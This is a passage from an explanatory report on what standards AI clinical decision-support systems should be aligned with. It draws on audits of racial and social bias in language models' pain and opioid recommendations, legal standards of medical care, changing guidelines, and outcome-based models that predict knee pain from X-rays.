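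The models also considered some of these patients riskier. Omar and colleagues combined three of the models' ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 10:

risk score = (addiction risk + drug-seeking risk + (10 − compliance)) / 3

Homeless patients had a combined risk score of 4.27, compared with 2.84 for unlabeled patients. Omar and colleagues find it hard to reconcile a higher risk of addiction and misuse with more opioids. But nearly two-thirds of the difference comes from ratings of how well patients would comply with their treatment plans, which were 4.66 for homeless patients and 7.39 for unlabeled ones. Low expected compliance is still a strange reason to give homeless patients more opioids, but the contradiction is smaller than the combined score suggests.

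Low-income patients also had higher risk scores, and they got fewer opioids than unlabeled patients. So did middle-income patients, though no obvious stereotype links them to drug misuse. The models' responses to labels don't seem to follow a consistent rule for who should get opioids.

The models assigned almost the same pain scores to every group. Omar and colleagues infer that the models perceived everyone's pain alike, but each case included the patient's own rating, so the models may just have repeated it. In a pilot test of four models by Young and Matthews, two copied the patient's number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers.

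### Twenty-four configurations and 1,386 comparisons

Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating from their cases before running the main audit. They first tested four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on six cases they had drafted with Claude's help. These included a broken thigh bone, a sickle cell crisis and a migraine. They then tested 24 configurations of 17 models on the same cases, and 17 of those configurations on the 50 Q-Pain cases. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as step-by-step reasoning switched on.

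Each patient was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. Some prompts included the patient's race and gender explicitly. Others included only a name, such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington, because a model trained to be careful about race might be less careful when race isn't mentioned. The Q-Pain cases still used "he" or "she." Young and Matthews compared every other group with White men.

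None of the 1,386 comparisons, including those of women with men, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a looser correction within a single configuration, and all six favored Black patients. The largest of these differences was in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on, which offered an opioid to White men in 84% of answers and to Black men about 10 percentage points more often.

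The table shows results for some of the configurations on the Q-Pain cases when the prompt stated race and sex. The last column gives the biggest difference between White men and any other group in how often the model offered an opioid.

| Configuration | White men offered an opioid | White men given the high dose | Largest difference in offers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, run locally | 74% | 6% | 0 |
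| Gemma 3 12B, run online | 76% | 31% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 97% | 11% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 84% | 8% | 10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 26% | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 93% | 0.7 |

One result from the smaller study shows how the choice of names can mislead an audit. When Gemma 3 saw only names, it rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Young and Matthews used two names for each group, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the White men's names. The other groups' pain ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit might have reported a bias against White men. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between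 the two names, so it may be due to chance.

### How large a gap could the audit have missed?

None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction, but nearly half of them (672) could not have been, however biased the model was. Those 672 used only the six cases that Young and Matthews had drafted. If a model treated Black women worse than White men in all six, the smallest possible P value would be 2/64, or 0.031, but correcting for comparisons with seven groups requires a P value below about 0.007. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from the 50 Q-Pain cases.

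That evidence is strong for pain ratings. In 237 of 238 comparisons, Young and Matthews could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on the 0–10 scale. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, the ratings of trainees with more false beliefs differed by 0.45 points. A model with a bias that large would almost certainly have shown it in Young and Matthews' comparisons.

The results for opioids are less certain, because a yes-or-no decision varies more from case to case. Young and Matthews could rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in 229 of 238 comparisons of how often models offered an opioid. But the gap between Black and White patients in the national survey of emergency departments was 8 points, so a 10-point margin is too wide to exclude a gap of that size. Young and Matthews could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in 170 comparisons of offers and 118 of 238 comparisons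 of high doses. With the six drafted cases alone, they couldn't exclude gaps of about 20 points.

Still, most of these models probably do not have an 8-point gap against Black patients. In most configurations, the largest estimated difference in offers for any group was under 5 points, and the differences went in both directions. A smaller gap, or a large one in a few models, remains possible.

The analysis was also exploratory, because Young and Matthews wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. They used one wording of the prompt and required short answers in a fixed format. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were mostly small, inexpensive ones, so the results may not apply to those companies' strongest systems.

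### Why the gap might not appear

Young and Matthews think the simplest explanation is that safety training has removed the most direct form of this bias. GPT-2 and GPT-3 came before companies routinely trained models on human feedback, and most later models have looked fairer. But many other things also changed between these generations. GPT-3's gap was also only 1.8 points, which is too small for the 2026 audit to detect reliably, so there may have been little improvement to explain.

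No hidden bias appeared when prompts gave just a name instead of stating the patient's race. It should have appeared if safety training had taught models to be careful only when a prompt mentions race. With stated race, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', typically by about 0.03 points, while 12 of 17 did with names, typically by 0.02 points. DeepSeek's 10-point difference in offers to Black men also shrank to 5 points or less with names. Some models seem to be slightly more generous when a prompt uses the word "Black." Names are an imperfect test, though, because several in the drafted cases come from a famous experiment on job applications, so a model might recognize what the researchers are doing.

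The cases themselves probably explain more. They are short and clear, and the medical details accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in each model's pain ratings on Q-Pain, which leaves little for the patient's identity to influence. Among doctors, the treatment gap between Black and White patients seems to have closed for broken bones but not for pain that is harder to verify. Bias is therefore least likely to appear in an audit made up of clear cases.

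Real charts can also be biased before a model reads them; for example, they may lack a pain score more often for women. Young and Matthews also cite research by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which a single sentence containing stigmatizing language led models to recommend less aggressive treatment. A model could therefore ignore race and still undertreat a Black patient because of how someone described them.

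The models may also be fairer than doctors because, for example, they don't see patients' faces, which seem to affect how people judge pain. But Hoffman and colleagues' trainees didn't see faces either, and their pain ratings showed no significant overall gap, so people may look almost as fair as language models on the same kind of test. Logé and colleagues designed Q-Pain so that researchers could also give it to clinicians, which would allow a direct comparison.

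All of these audits tested general-purpose models, so the reassuring results don't carry over to a model trained to imitate a hospital's own prescriptions.

### Bias in other clinical tasks

Audits of other medical decisions have found larger effects. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study that tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. They also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients.

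In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ten models gave 136,000 answers about patients with digestive problems. The clearest differences were again in mental health. Compared with the control group, the odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients, 1.50 times for Black transgender women, and 1.49 times for patients with low incomes.

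Young and Matthews review several audits of triage, the decision about who needs care most urgently. In their own earlier audit, changing the patient's gender changed five models' answers 9.9% to 43.8% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without each model's noise floor, the rate at which its answers change anyway. Another study they cite measured floors of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, so the 9.9% might be entirely noise, but the 43.8% probably isn't. A third audit, by Jarrett and colleagues, checked triage decisions against what later happened to patients. A history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

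That fits Omar and colleagues' results, in which homelessness affected opioid recommendations much more than race did. Companies may have worked harder to prevent racial bias than bias against homeless people. Models may also treat housing or psychiatric history as medically relevant, which it sometimes is, and give it too much weight.

Racial stereotypes haven't disappeared from the models, though. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 imaginary cases of 18 medical conditions in American patients. Compared with American health statistics, the share of Black patients for the typical condition was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. An earlier study found that GPT-4's share was 15 points too high. Docking and colleagues read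 a sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found that the model had chosen the patient's race based on which groups a disease is "more prevalent in."

A model can evidently associate diseases with race very strongly when it invents a patient, yet still give Black and White patients the same pain rating when a researcher describes them. Whether those associations affect treatment may depend on how much the prompt leaves the model to fill in, which could be quite a lot when a chart is long or ambiguous.

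### Equal answers can be equally wrong

Gemma 3, run locally, offered an opioid in 74% of its answers about White men and 74% of its answers about every other group. That makes it the fairest model in the table by the usual measure, and it would pass a counterfactual audit perfectly. But Logé and colleagues wrote all 50 cases so that the patient should be offered an opioid. By that standard, the model wrongly refused opioids in 26% of its answers about each group.

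Those refusals are mistakes only if Q-Pain is right that the patients should get opioids. Twenty of the 50 cases involve chronic pain, half of them in patients without cancer, and many doctors have become more reluctant to prescribe opioids for chronic pain. A cautious doctor might prefer Gemma's answers to those of Llama 3.3 70B, which offered an opioid every time. The audit can't settle this, because it only compares each model's answers about one patient with its answers about another.

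The doses vary even more between models. For the same White men, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 in 93%. In one case, the low dose is 0.5 milligrams of intravenous hydromorphone, a strong opioid, and the high dose is 1 milligram. Q-Pain's reference answer is the low dose in all 50 cases, but Logé and colleagues considered both doses acceptable. Full agreement with the reference answers ranged from 5% for Llama 3.2 to 85% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Llama 3.2 may well be recommending too much, but we can't tell from a test that accepts either dose.

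A patient's treatment could therefore depend much more on which model the hospital uses than on the patient's race. It could also depend on how the hospital runs the model. Gemma 3 gave the high dose in 6% of answers when Young and Matthews ran a compressed copy on their own computer, and in 31% when they used a less compressed copy online. Compression may not be the cause, because the two copies also ran on different software and received differently formatted prompts. But a hospital that audits one version still can't assume that another will recommend the same doses.

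An unequal answer isn't necessarily wrong, either. Omar and colleagues used the unlabeled patient as their baseline, but this baseline shows only what a model recommends when it has less information about the patient. If a homeless patient has nowhere safe to store pills, or can't easily come back for a second visit, a good doctor might choose a different treatment. The audit shows that the label changed the recommendation, but judging whether it should have requires working out what each patient needs.

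Counterfactual audits are worst at detecting errors that affect everyone. In the study of 77 emergency patients, doctors rated pain an average of 0.7 points lower than the patients did. If a model learned to subtract that amount from every patient's pain score, comparing groups would not reveal the error.

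## Would an idealized professional norm be a better target?

Developers who choose an idealized norm try to make the model do what a well-informed, consistent and conscientious doctor would do. They can then count a decision as wrong even if most real doctors would make it, which is impossible when those doctors' decisions are the standard. But no records exist of the ideal doctor's decisions, so developers have to work out what they would be.

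### Guidelines, blinded experts and roles

Written guidelines are the easiest version of the norm to use because they already exist and anyone can check a recommendation against them. For the 2,000 patients with broken bones, NICE's advice would determine most of what a system should do. It gives less guidance for a frail patient with a broken wrist, failing kidneys and a past addiction, since there may be a separate guideline for each problem but none for the combination.

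Developers can also ask experts to judge cases under better conditions than a crowded emergency department offers, with time to think, the research at hand, and the patient's name and race removed. A model may still detect race from the notes when race is hidden from it, as in Adam and colleagues' study, but this helps it predict the labels much less if the physicians who wrote them didn't know the patient's race. At ClinAlign's rate of about two dollars a question, new judgments on 2,000 fracture cases would cost around $4,000, although a chart takes longer to read than a question to a chatbot.

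Blinded experts still depend on what other people wrote. If a nurse never recorded a woman's pain score, the expert has no score to use. Hiding race also makes decisions equal, but not necessarily right. In the example of the four doctors, it could lead doctor D, who underestimates White patients' addiction risk, to overtreat Black patients as well.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favors aligning an AI system with standards for its role. A tool that only suggests painkillers needs criteria for that task, while a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, leaves hard choices to the person who has to live with them, and sometimes puts that person's values ahead of an immediate request. If a patient with a broken arm turns down painkillers because the ward looks busy, a good assistant would probably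 ask again.

### What would an ideal observer approve of?

Philosophers proposed standards like this long before AI alignment was a concern. In 1952, Roderick Firth argued that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every nonmoral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone involved is feeling, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Such an observer couldn't underestimate Black patients' pain, as doctor B does. Richard Brandt defended a related theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) would have an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

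Nobody can consult the ideal observer. Two panels of specialists who disagreed about opioids for chronic back pain could each insist that a fully informed doctor would agree with them, and a developer could not check either claim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice, and offers role-based standards as a more limited alternative.

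An ideal person can also be a bad example for someone less capable. In a case philosophers often discuss, a squash player has just lost badly. A perfectly calm player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But the real player is angry enough to punch the winner at that distance, so should leave the court instead. Peter Railton deals with this in his version of the theory by asking what an ideal version of you would want for you, given your actual weaknesses.

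Decision support needs the same adjustment. An ideal doctor who has examined a patient might send them home with two days of pills and phone them in the morning. A system that has only the chart and can't phone anyone should do what the ideal doctor would advise a system with those limits to do, rather than just copy the prescription. That might mean asking the human doctor for more information.

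Better information isn't always enough, either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, including under oppressive conditions. A patient who has been refused strong pain relief for years may stop asking for it, even if they have no false beliefs for better information to correct. An idealized norm therefore has to include a view about which preferences deserve weight, which medical facts alone can't supply.

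### A good assistant may not be a good doctor

In a February 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that "like a high-integrity human assistant," its models should empower users to make their own best decisions. This ideal is based on a role, but a doctor's duties differ from an assistant's.

The difference shows in how OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out this behavior, ranks instructions. Fixed rules from OpenAI come first, followed by OpenAI's other system-level rules, instructions from the developer who built the product, and requests from the user. Suppose a hospital builds a pain-advice tool on an OpenAI model and instructs it never to suggest opioids at discharge. The model should ordinarily obey unless a higher rule applies, such as one against causing direct physical harm. A doctor at the same hospital owes the patient a duty that the employer can't override. The tool's user may even be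 the doctor rather than the patient.

The *Model Spec* classifies wrong medication doses as errors of execution, in which a model understands its task but carries it out badly. That description fits a misplaced decimal point, but it fits less well when experts disagree about the right dose or when the user's request contains the mistake. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter a good deal in pain treatment, for example if a doctor asks for a lower dose because Black patients supposedly have less sensitive nerves.

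### How courts judge common practice

Courts have long had to decide whether people can defend a decision by showing that others in their field do the same. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges along the American coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. The tugs had no radio receivers that could have warned them of the storm. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found their owner at fault even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. Hand reasoned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices (quoted in Hall, 2025, *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*). Hall adds that American law doesn't fully apply this rule to professionals. If they agree on how to do something competently, a jury may not overrule them.

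English law has also deferred to doctors. Under the *Bolam* test (1957), quoted in *Differentiating Negligent Standards of Care in Diagnosis*, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper. *Does doctor know best?* describes how *Bolitho* (1997) qualified this test. A two-year-old had suffered brain damage after doctors failed to come, and experts disagreed about whether a doctor who came should have put a tube in the child's airway. The House of Lords ruled that judges may examine experts' reasoning and that an expert's opinion must have "a logical basis," as quoted in *Reasonable expectations of privacy in non-disclosure of familial genetic risk*. According to *Critical care and the law*, the later *McCulloch* case confirmed that *Bolam* still governs which treatments a doctor should offer.

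In 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence state courts, approved a new standard for malpractice. It requires doctors to provide the care that similar doctors regard as competent, even if most don't provide it. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, describe it as a shift from customary practice toward reasonable care, though they expect many courts to keep relying on custom for now. Nikolic (2026), in *Regarded as Competent*, argues that the standard leaves a gap where the profession's opinion conflicts with the evidence. In one of the Institute's illustrations, the plaintiff's expert says that a surgeon's older tourniquet technique damages nerves, but the surgeon isn't negligent because a respectable minority of surgeons still uses it. Nikolic would stop protecting an accepted practice once the evidence shows that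 it exposes patients to foreseeable harm that a competent, informed doctor would avoid.

These tests lead to different conclusions about pain treatment. At the Atlanta hospital, 43% of Black patients with broken bones got no painkiller, so a doctor who gave none could point to common practice. That defense would be weaker under the Institute's standard, since few doctors would say it is competent to give no painkiller for a broken bone. But if a doctor prescribes too little because of a false belief that Black patients feel less pain, and most colleagues share that belief, they might regard the prescription as competent. Only Nikolic's version would clearly count it as a mistake, so developers need something like that version if they want to correct shared bias.

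The law is still a limited model for an AI system because it sets a minimum. Under *Bolam*, a doctor doesn't need the highest skill, while Hall notes that guidelines often describe ideal care. Authoritative guidelines can also conflict. In Hall's example, an official US task force advises mammograms every two years for women at ordinary risk, and the American Cancer Society recommends them annually. A court can accept both, but a system that tells a doctor when to book the next scan has to choose one. Developers also can't count on courts to improve medical norms. In *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*, Hall concludes that this branch of law adapts to existing practices and is poorly suited to leading reform.

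### Professional norms that later changed

A system that followed professional norms faithfully would have made some serious mistakes over the past 30 years. In the mid-1990s, the American Pain Society began promoting pain as "the fifth vital sign," which staff should check as routinely as pulse or blood pressure. The US veterans' health service adopted the idea by 1999, and in 2001 the main body that accredits American hospitals introduced standards requiring them to assess pain. Many patients had been going without pain relief, which the campaign was meant to address, but it made a high pain score look like something to bring down, and opioids were the obvious way to do that. Opioid makers, including Purdue Pharma, also funded some of the organizations involved.

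In 2016, the American Medical Association voted to stop treating pain as a vital sign. Nobody can say exactly how much the campaign to treat it as one contributed to overprescribing, because OxyContin went on sale at about the same time. But an AI system built in 2002 to satisfy the new pain standards might well have recommended opioids too freely for everyone, while treating groups more equally than doctors did.

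The next major norm, a 2016 guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), instead urged caution in prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It advised primary care doctors to avoid exceeding the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day, or to justify carefully any decision to do so. It did not cover active cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care. Insurers and state governments turned its recommended figures into firm limits, and some doctors cut long-term patients' doses abruptly. The people who wrote the guideline objected in 2019 that it was being misapplied. The CDC's 2022 revision removed the numerical ceilings from its main recommendations and warned against treating those recommendations as inflexible rules.

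Much of the harm came from people treating advice as a rule, and AI developers could easily do the same. The 2016 guideline left room for judgment, so a doctor following it could leave the dose unchanged for a patient who had been stable for years on 120 milligrams a day, and record the reasons. But if a developer scored a model only by whether it stayed under 90 milligrams, the model would learn to recommend a cut.

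A professional norm can also contain explicit racial bias, as formulas for kidney function show. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 formula multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. In the US, adults can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A patient whose estimate was 18 without the adjustment would have scored 20.9 if Black, and would have had to get sicker before starting the wait.

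In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. The US transplant network banned adjusting for race the following year, and later required hospitals to correct Black patients' waiting times. The old formula was explicit and consistent, and well-informed experts had fitted it to data, so it met much of the description of an idealized norm. The new one still tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black patients and overestimate it in others. Choosing it meant deciding which errors do more damage, as well as which formula fits the data.

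Still, the formula was easier to challenge than bias in ordinary prescribing, because anyone could read the number 1.159, ask where it came from and campaign to remove it. If doctors had discounted Black patients' test results to the same degree without saying so, researchers would have needed thousands of charts to detect it, and would then have had to argue about its cause, as they still do with pain.

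### Who decides which beliefs are errors?

Developers can't use a simple rule such as "reject any claim that Black and White bodies differ." Four of the statements that Hoffman and colleagues showed to medical trainees were true, including one that Black people have denser bones. Somebody has to judge such claims one by one. Members of the profession that holds the beliefs may approve their own mistakes, and outsiders may not know enough to spot them.

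*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate the standards it follows. For a pain-advice system, that would presumably include patients, doctors, nurses and perhaps families who have lost someone to an overdose. The paper warns against adding up everyone's preferences, since a majority can favor rules that harm a minority. People with sickle cell disease, who often need strong opioids during a crisis, would usually be outvoted by people worried about addiction. A better test is whether the sickle cell patients could reasonably accept the rule too.

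Negotiation suits some of these disagreements much better than others. Patients have as much right as doctors to help decide how much pain relief is worth a given risk of addiction. But whether that risk is 3% or 4% is a factual question, which a committee can't settle by agreeing on an answer. Nikolic's standard makes more sense for factual questions because it requires professional opinion to fit the evidence.

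In practice, though, guidelines combine factual estimates with value judgments. A panel that recommends a week of opioids after an operation has estimated how long the pain will last and how many people will misuse the pills, and has decided how much misuse is worth tolerating. Developers should ask the panel to record these separately, so that someone who later finds a better figure for misuse can update it without reopening the whole negotiation.

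### What if the gap has already closed?

A norm that corrects for doctors' errors goes out of date when doctors improve. Suppose a developer had trained a model on the 2003–2008 fracture charts in Jehle and colleagues' data, and corrected the bias by adding 6.3 percentage points to Black patients' rate of opioid treatment to close the gap. By 2021–2023, doctors were giving opioids to about 45% of both groups. If the developer kept retraining the model on new charts and kept the correction, it would now recommend opioids for about 51% of Black patients, creating a gap of about 6 points the other way.

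People and models that have learned about the disparity may already overcorrect for it. Possible examples are the trainees who rated the Black patient's pain higher and the DeepSeek model that offered opioids more often to Black men. Nobody has shown that either was overcorrecting, but a norm of compensating for undertreatment would encourage models to do so.

A norm that refers to the patient's condition avoids this problem. "Offer relief that matches the reported pain" requires the same treatment whether or not doctors have stopped discriminating. It would also address the remaining gap for Hispanic patients without anyone having to measure it first. Such a norm can still become outdated if the medical evidence changes, as the CDC's advice did, so developers would need to review it regularly.

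Developers would also need to make sure that the model follows the updated guideline. A language model's training text includes years of articles based on old advice, and these remain after a professional body revises that advice. In Omiye and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-4 still justified adjusting kidney function estimates for race with a false claim about Black people's muscle mass. One remedy is to give the model the current guideline with each case instead of retraining it.

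### Giving models the guidelines to read

*Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) tested this approach in an experiment called Q-PAIN++. It used the ten Q-Pain cases about pain after surgery in which the patient should get an opioid. Each case had eight versions, covering four races and two genders. The model had to decide whether to prescribe an opioid and whether to supply enough for one week ("low") or four ("high"). GPT-3 had given refusal a probability of about 26% on the same cases, but all four models tested in Q-PAIN++ chose to prescribe almost every time, so the yes-or-no question was no longer informative.

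Roy and colleagues then added two answers, "medium" (two weeks) and "none of the above," and left the patient's description unchanged. If a model has good grounds for choosing one week, the extra answers shouldn't matter. The researchers also ran both versions with guideline passages in the prompt. Software searched 77 guidelines on pain and surgical care, including the CDC's from 2022, and inserted the ten most relevant passages, ignoring the patient's name and demographic details in the search. The table shows how often each model chose the supply that matched the expert label.

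| Model | No guidelines, two supplies | No guidelines, extra answers | With guidelines, two supplies | With guidelines, extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 10% | 96% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 67.5% | 95% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 58.8% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0% | 88% | 62.5% |

The extra answers lowered accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points without guidelines and 14 points with them. Roy and colleagues also report retention, which is a model's accuracy with the extra answers divided by its accuracy without them. Mean retention rose from 0.47 without guidelines to 0.85 with them. Part of that increase comes from Llama, whose accuracy was low even before the extra answers were added. For the three OpenAI models alone, the mean rose from 0.62 to 0.89.

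When extra answers were added, two models lost more accuracy with guidelines than without. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by about 40 points with guidelines and 10 without, and Llama's fell by 25.5 points with guidelines and 15 without. Llama couldn't have lost more than 15 points without guidelines because it started at 15%, and all four models were still more accurate with guidelines than without when they had the extra answers. But with guidelines, GPT-4o mini matched the label 96% of the time when it had two supplies to choose from and only 56% with the longer list. A hospital couldn't rely on it to apply a guideline when a small change to an order form might change the prescription.

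The word "medium" seems to have influenced the answers, apart from the duration it stood for. Roy and colleagues ran a larger set of 1,600 prompts that added details such as psychiatric history and tolerance to opioids. Without guidelines, GPT-4o mini chose "medium" in 89.7% of these cases when it meant two weeks, and in 87.3% when it meant three. Changing the definition would therefore give most of these patients 50% more pills. GPT-5.4 responded more to the actual length, and its rate fell from 54.8% to 40.6%. The answers always appeared in the same order and each prompt ran only once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the middle position from that of the duration, or measure how much the answers vary by chance.

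The order of the guideline passages affected one of the four models. When Roy and colleagues reversed it, GPT-5.4 agreed to prescribe in 86% of the original cases, compared with 99% when the order was random. The other three models stayed at 97.5% or above. The passages contained the same advice each time, so GPT-5.4 was responding partly to their order.

An audit that compared only patient groups would have missed most of this. With the added medical details, differences between groups were small for every model except Llama without guidelines. Llama's differences disappeared when it had guidelines, perhaps partly because it then gave usable answers more often. In the original cases, the extra answers led GPT-4.1 mini to choose longer supplies for 40% of White patients and 30% of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 80 prompts.

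Accuracy in these results measures how often a model chose a one-week supply, because the one clinical expert who labeled the ten cases labeled them all "low." A model that gave every patient the smallest supply would score 100%. To find out whether the guidelines helped the models match treatment to the patient or just made them more cautious, researchers would need cases in which the guidelines support a longer supply.

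## Would patient outcomes be a better target?

With an outcome-based target, developers judge a system's advice by how patients fare. They don't have to copy doctors' decisions or work out what an ideal doctor would do, so the system could in principle correct an error that the whole profession shares. Some of the best evidence that this can work comes from research on knee pain.

### Predicting the patient's pain instead of the radiologist's grade

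Osteoarthritis gradually damages the cartilage and bone in a joint. Radiologists rate its severity on a knee X-ray with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4 and depends on signs such as bony growths and a narrowing gap between the bones. Doctors developed the grade in 1957 by studying White British patients. Stanford HAI (2021), Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, points out that low-income patients and Black patients report more pain than others with the same grade. The grade may miss some of the damage in their knees, or the same damage may hurt more because of something outside the knee, such as stress, which calls for different treatment than a damaged joint.

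A team that included the Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec used AI to compare these explanations. Their data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project that regularly X-rayed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how often each knee hurt and how much it hurt during activities such as straightening the leg. Their answers were converted to a pain score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain.

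The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people to predict each patient's own pain score. As a secondary task, the network had to predict the radiologist's grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, which steered it toward medically meaningful parts of the image. Radiologists' judgments therefore guided the training, but the main target was the pain that patients reported.

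The researchers then tested the network on 1,295 people whose data they had set aside. Black patients scored on average 10.6 points worse than other patients. The table shows how much of this gap and two others remained after adjustment for each measure of severity.

| Gap in pain score (points) | No adjustment | Adjusted for radiologist's grade | Adjusted for network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
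| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologist's grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap, and the network's score accounted for 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). A network trained to imitate radiologists could have reproduced the grade perfectly and still left about nine-tenths of the gap unexplained.

The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. The researchers retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large sets that included them. The network trained without Black patients accounted for roughly 21% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologist's grade did. The others accounted for roughly 44% on average, or 4.9 times as much as the grade.

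A different measure of severity could change who gets surgery, because surgeons more often replace knees with higher grades. The researchers simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible if the patient has severe pain and the X-ray shows severe disease. The share of Black patients' knees that were eligible rose from 11% with the radiologist's grade to 22% with the network's score. This happened even though the researchers set the cutoff so that both measures classed the same total number of knees as severe. In the same data, Black patients had 0.78 times the odds of having had knee surgery and 2.17 times the odds of taking opioids. Some of them may have been taking drugs for pain that surgery could have relieved. But the researchers call this analysis speculative, since they could not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether the newly eligible patients would benefit.

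More recent hospital records fit this account. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, used software to sort 20,030 patients with knee osteoarthritis into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had much worse pain than their X-rays would suggest, averaging 8 out of 10. Black patients made up 54% of that group and about 39% of all patients. Patients in this group were slower to get a knee replacement than those in the group with the most severe X-rays, even after the researchers adjusted for X-ray grade, pain, age, sex and race. They did not use the network from the earlier study, so their results can't show whether it would have found damage in these knees.

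### Can a knee X-ray show who drinks beer?

Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, trained networks on X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as saying that the results weren't due to "mere chance", although nobody thinks that eating beans leaves a mark on the knee.

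The likely explanation is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a pattern that happens to correlate with the answer in one dataset. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, showed that a network could identify which clinic an X-ray in this collection came from with over 95% accuracy. The clinics also differed in their patients and those patients' outcomes. If people near one clinic eat more beans, a network can predict who eats beans by recognizing the clinic's equipment. It could predict pain the same way if one clinic's patients were in more pain.

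Shortcuts are also hard to remove. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, researcher Brandon Hill explains that when his team stopped a network from using one shortcut, it learned another that it had not used before. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

This seriously challenges the claim that the extra pain comes from the knee. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) also notes that the pain researchers offer no causal explanation for it. But the Dartmouth researchers warn, as Health Imaging reports, that a network that can detect something doesn't necessarily use it for another task. Networks also sometimes find real signals that doctors can't see. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) gives the example of predicting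 blood pressure from photographs of the retina.

### Which checks answer the challenge?

The pain researchers had anticipated much of this. They trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site, so recognizing one clinic's equipment would be little help in the test. The score still accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the radiologist's grade. This is good evidence against the simplest shortcut, though the drop from 43% suggests that some of the original result may have depended on the site.

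They also checked whether the score predicted pain among otherwise similar people. Without adjustment, each extra point of predicted pain went with 0.94 points of reported pain. The figure was 0.77 after adjustment for site, age, sex, weight, past injuries, smoking, drinking and several other factors, and 0.83 after adjustment for race, income and education instead. A network that had only learned to recognize patients' race or drinking habits could not have predicted pain after adjustment for those factors.

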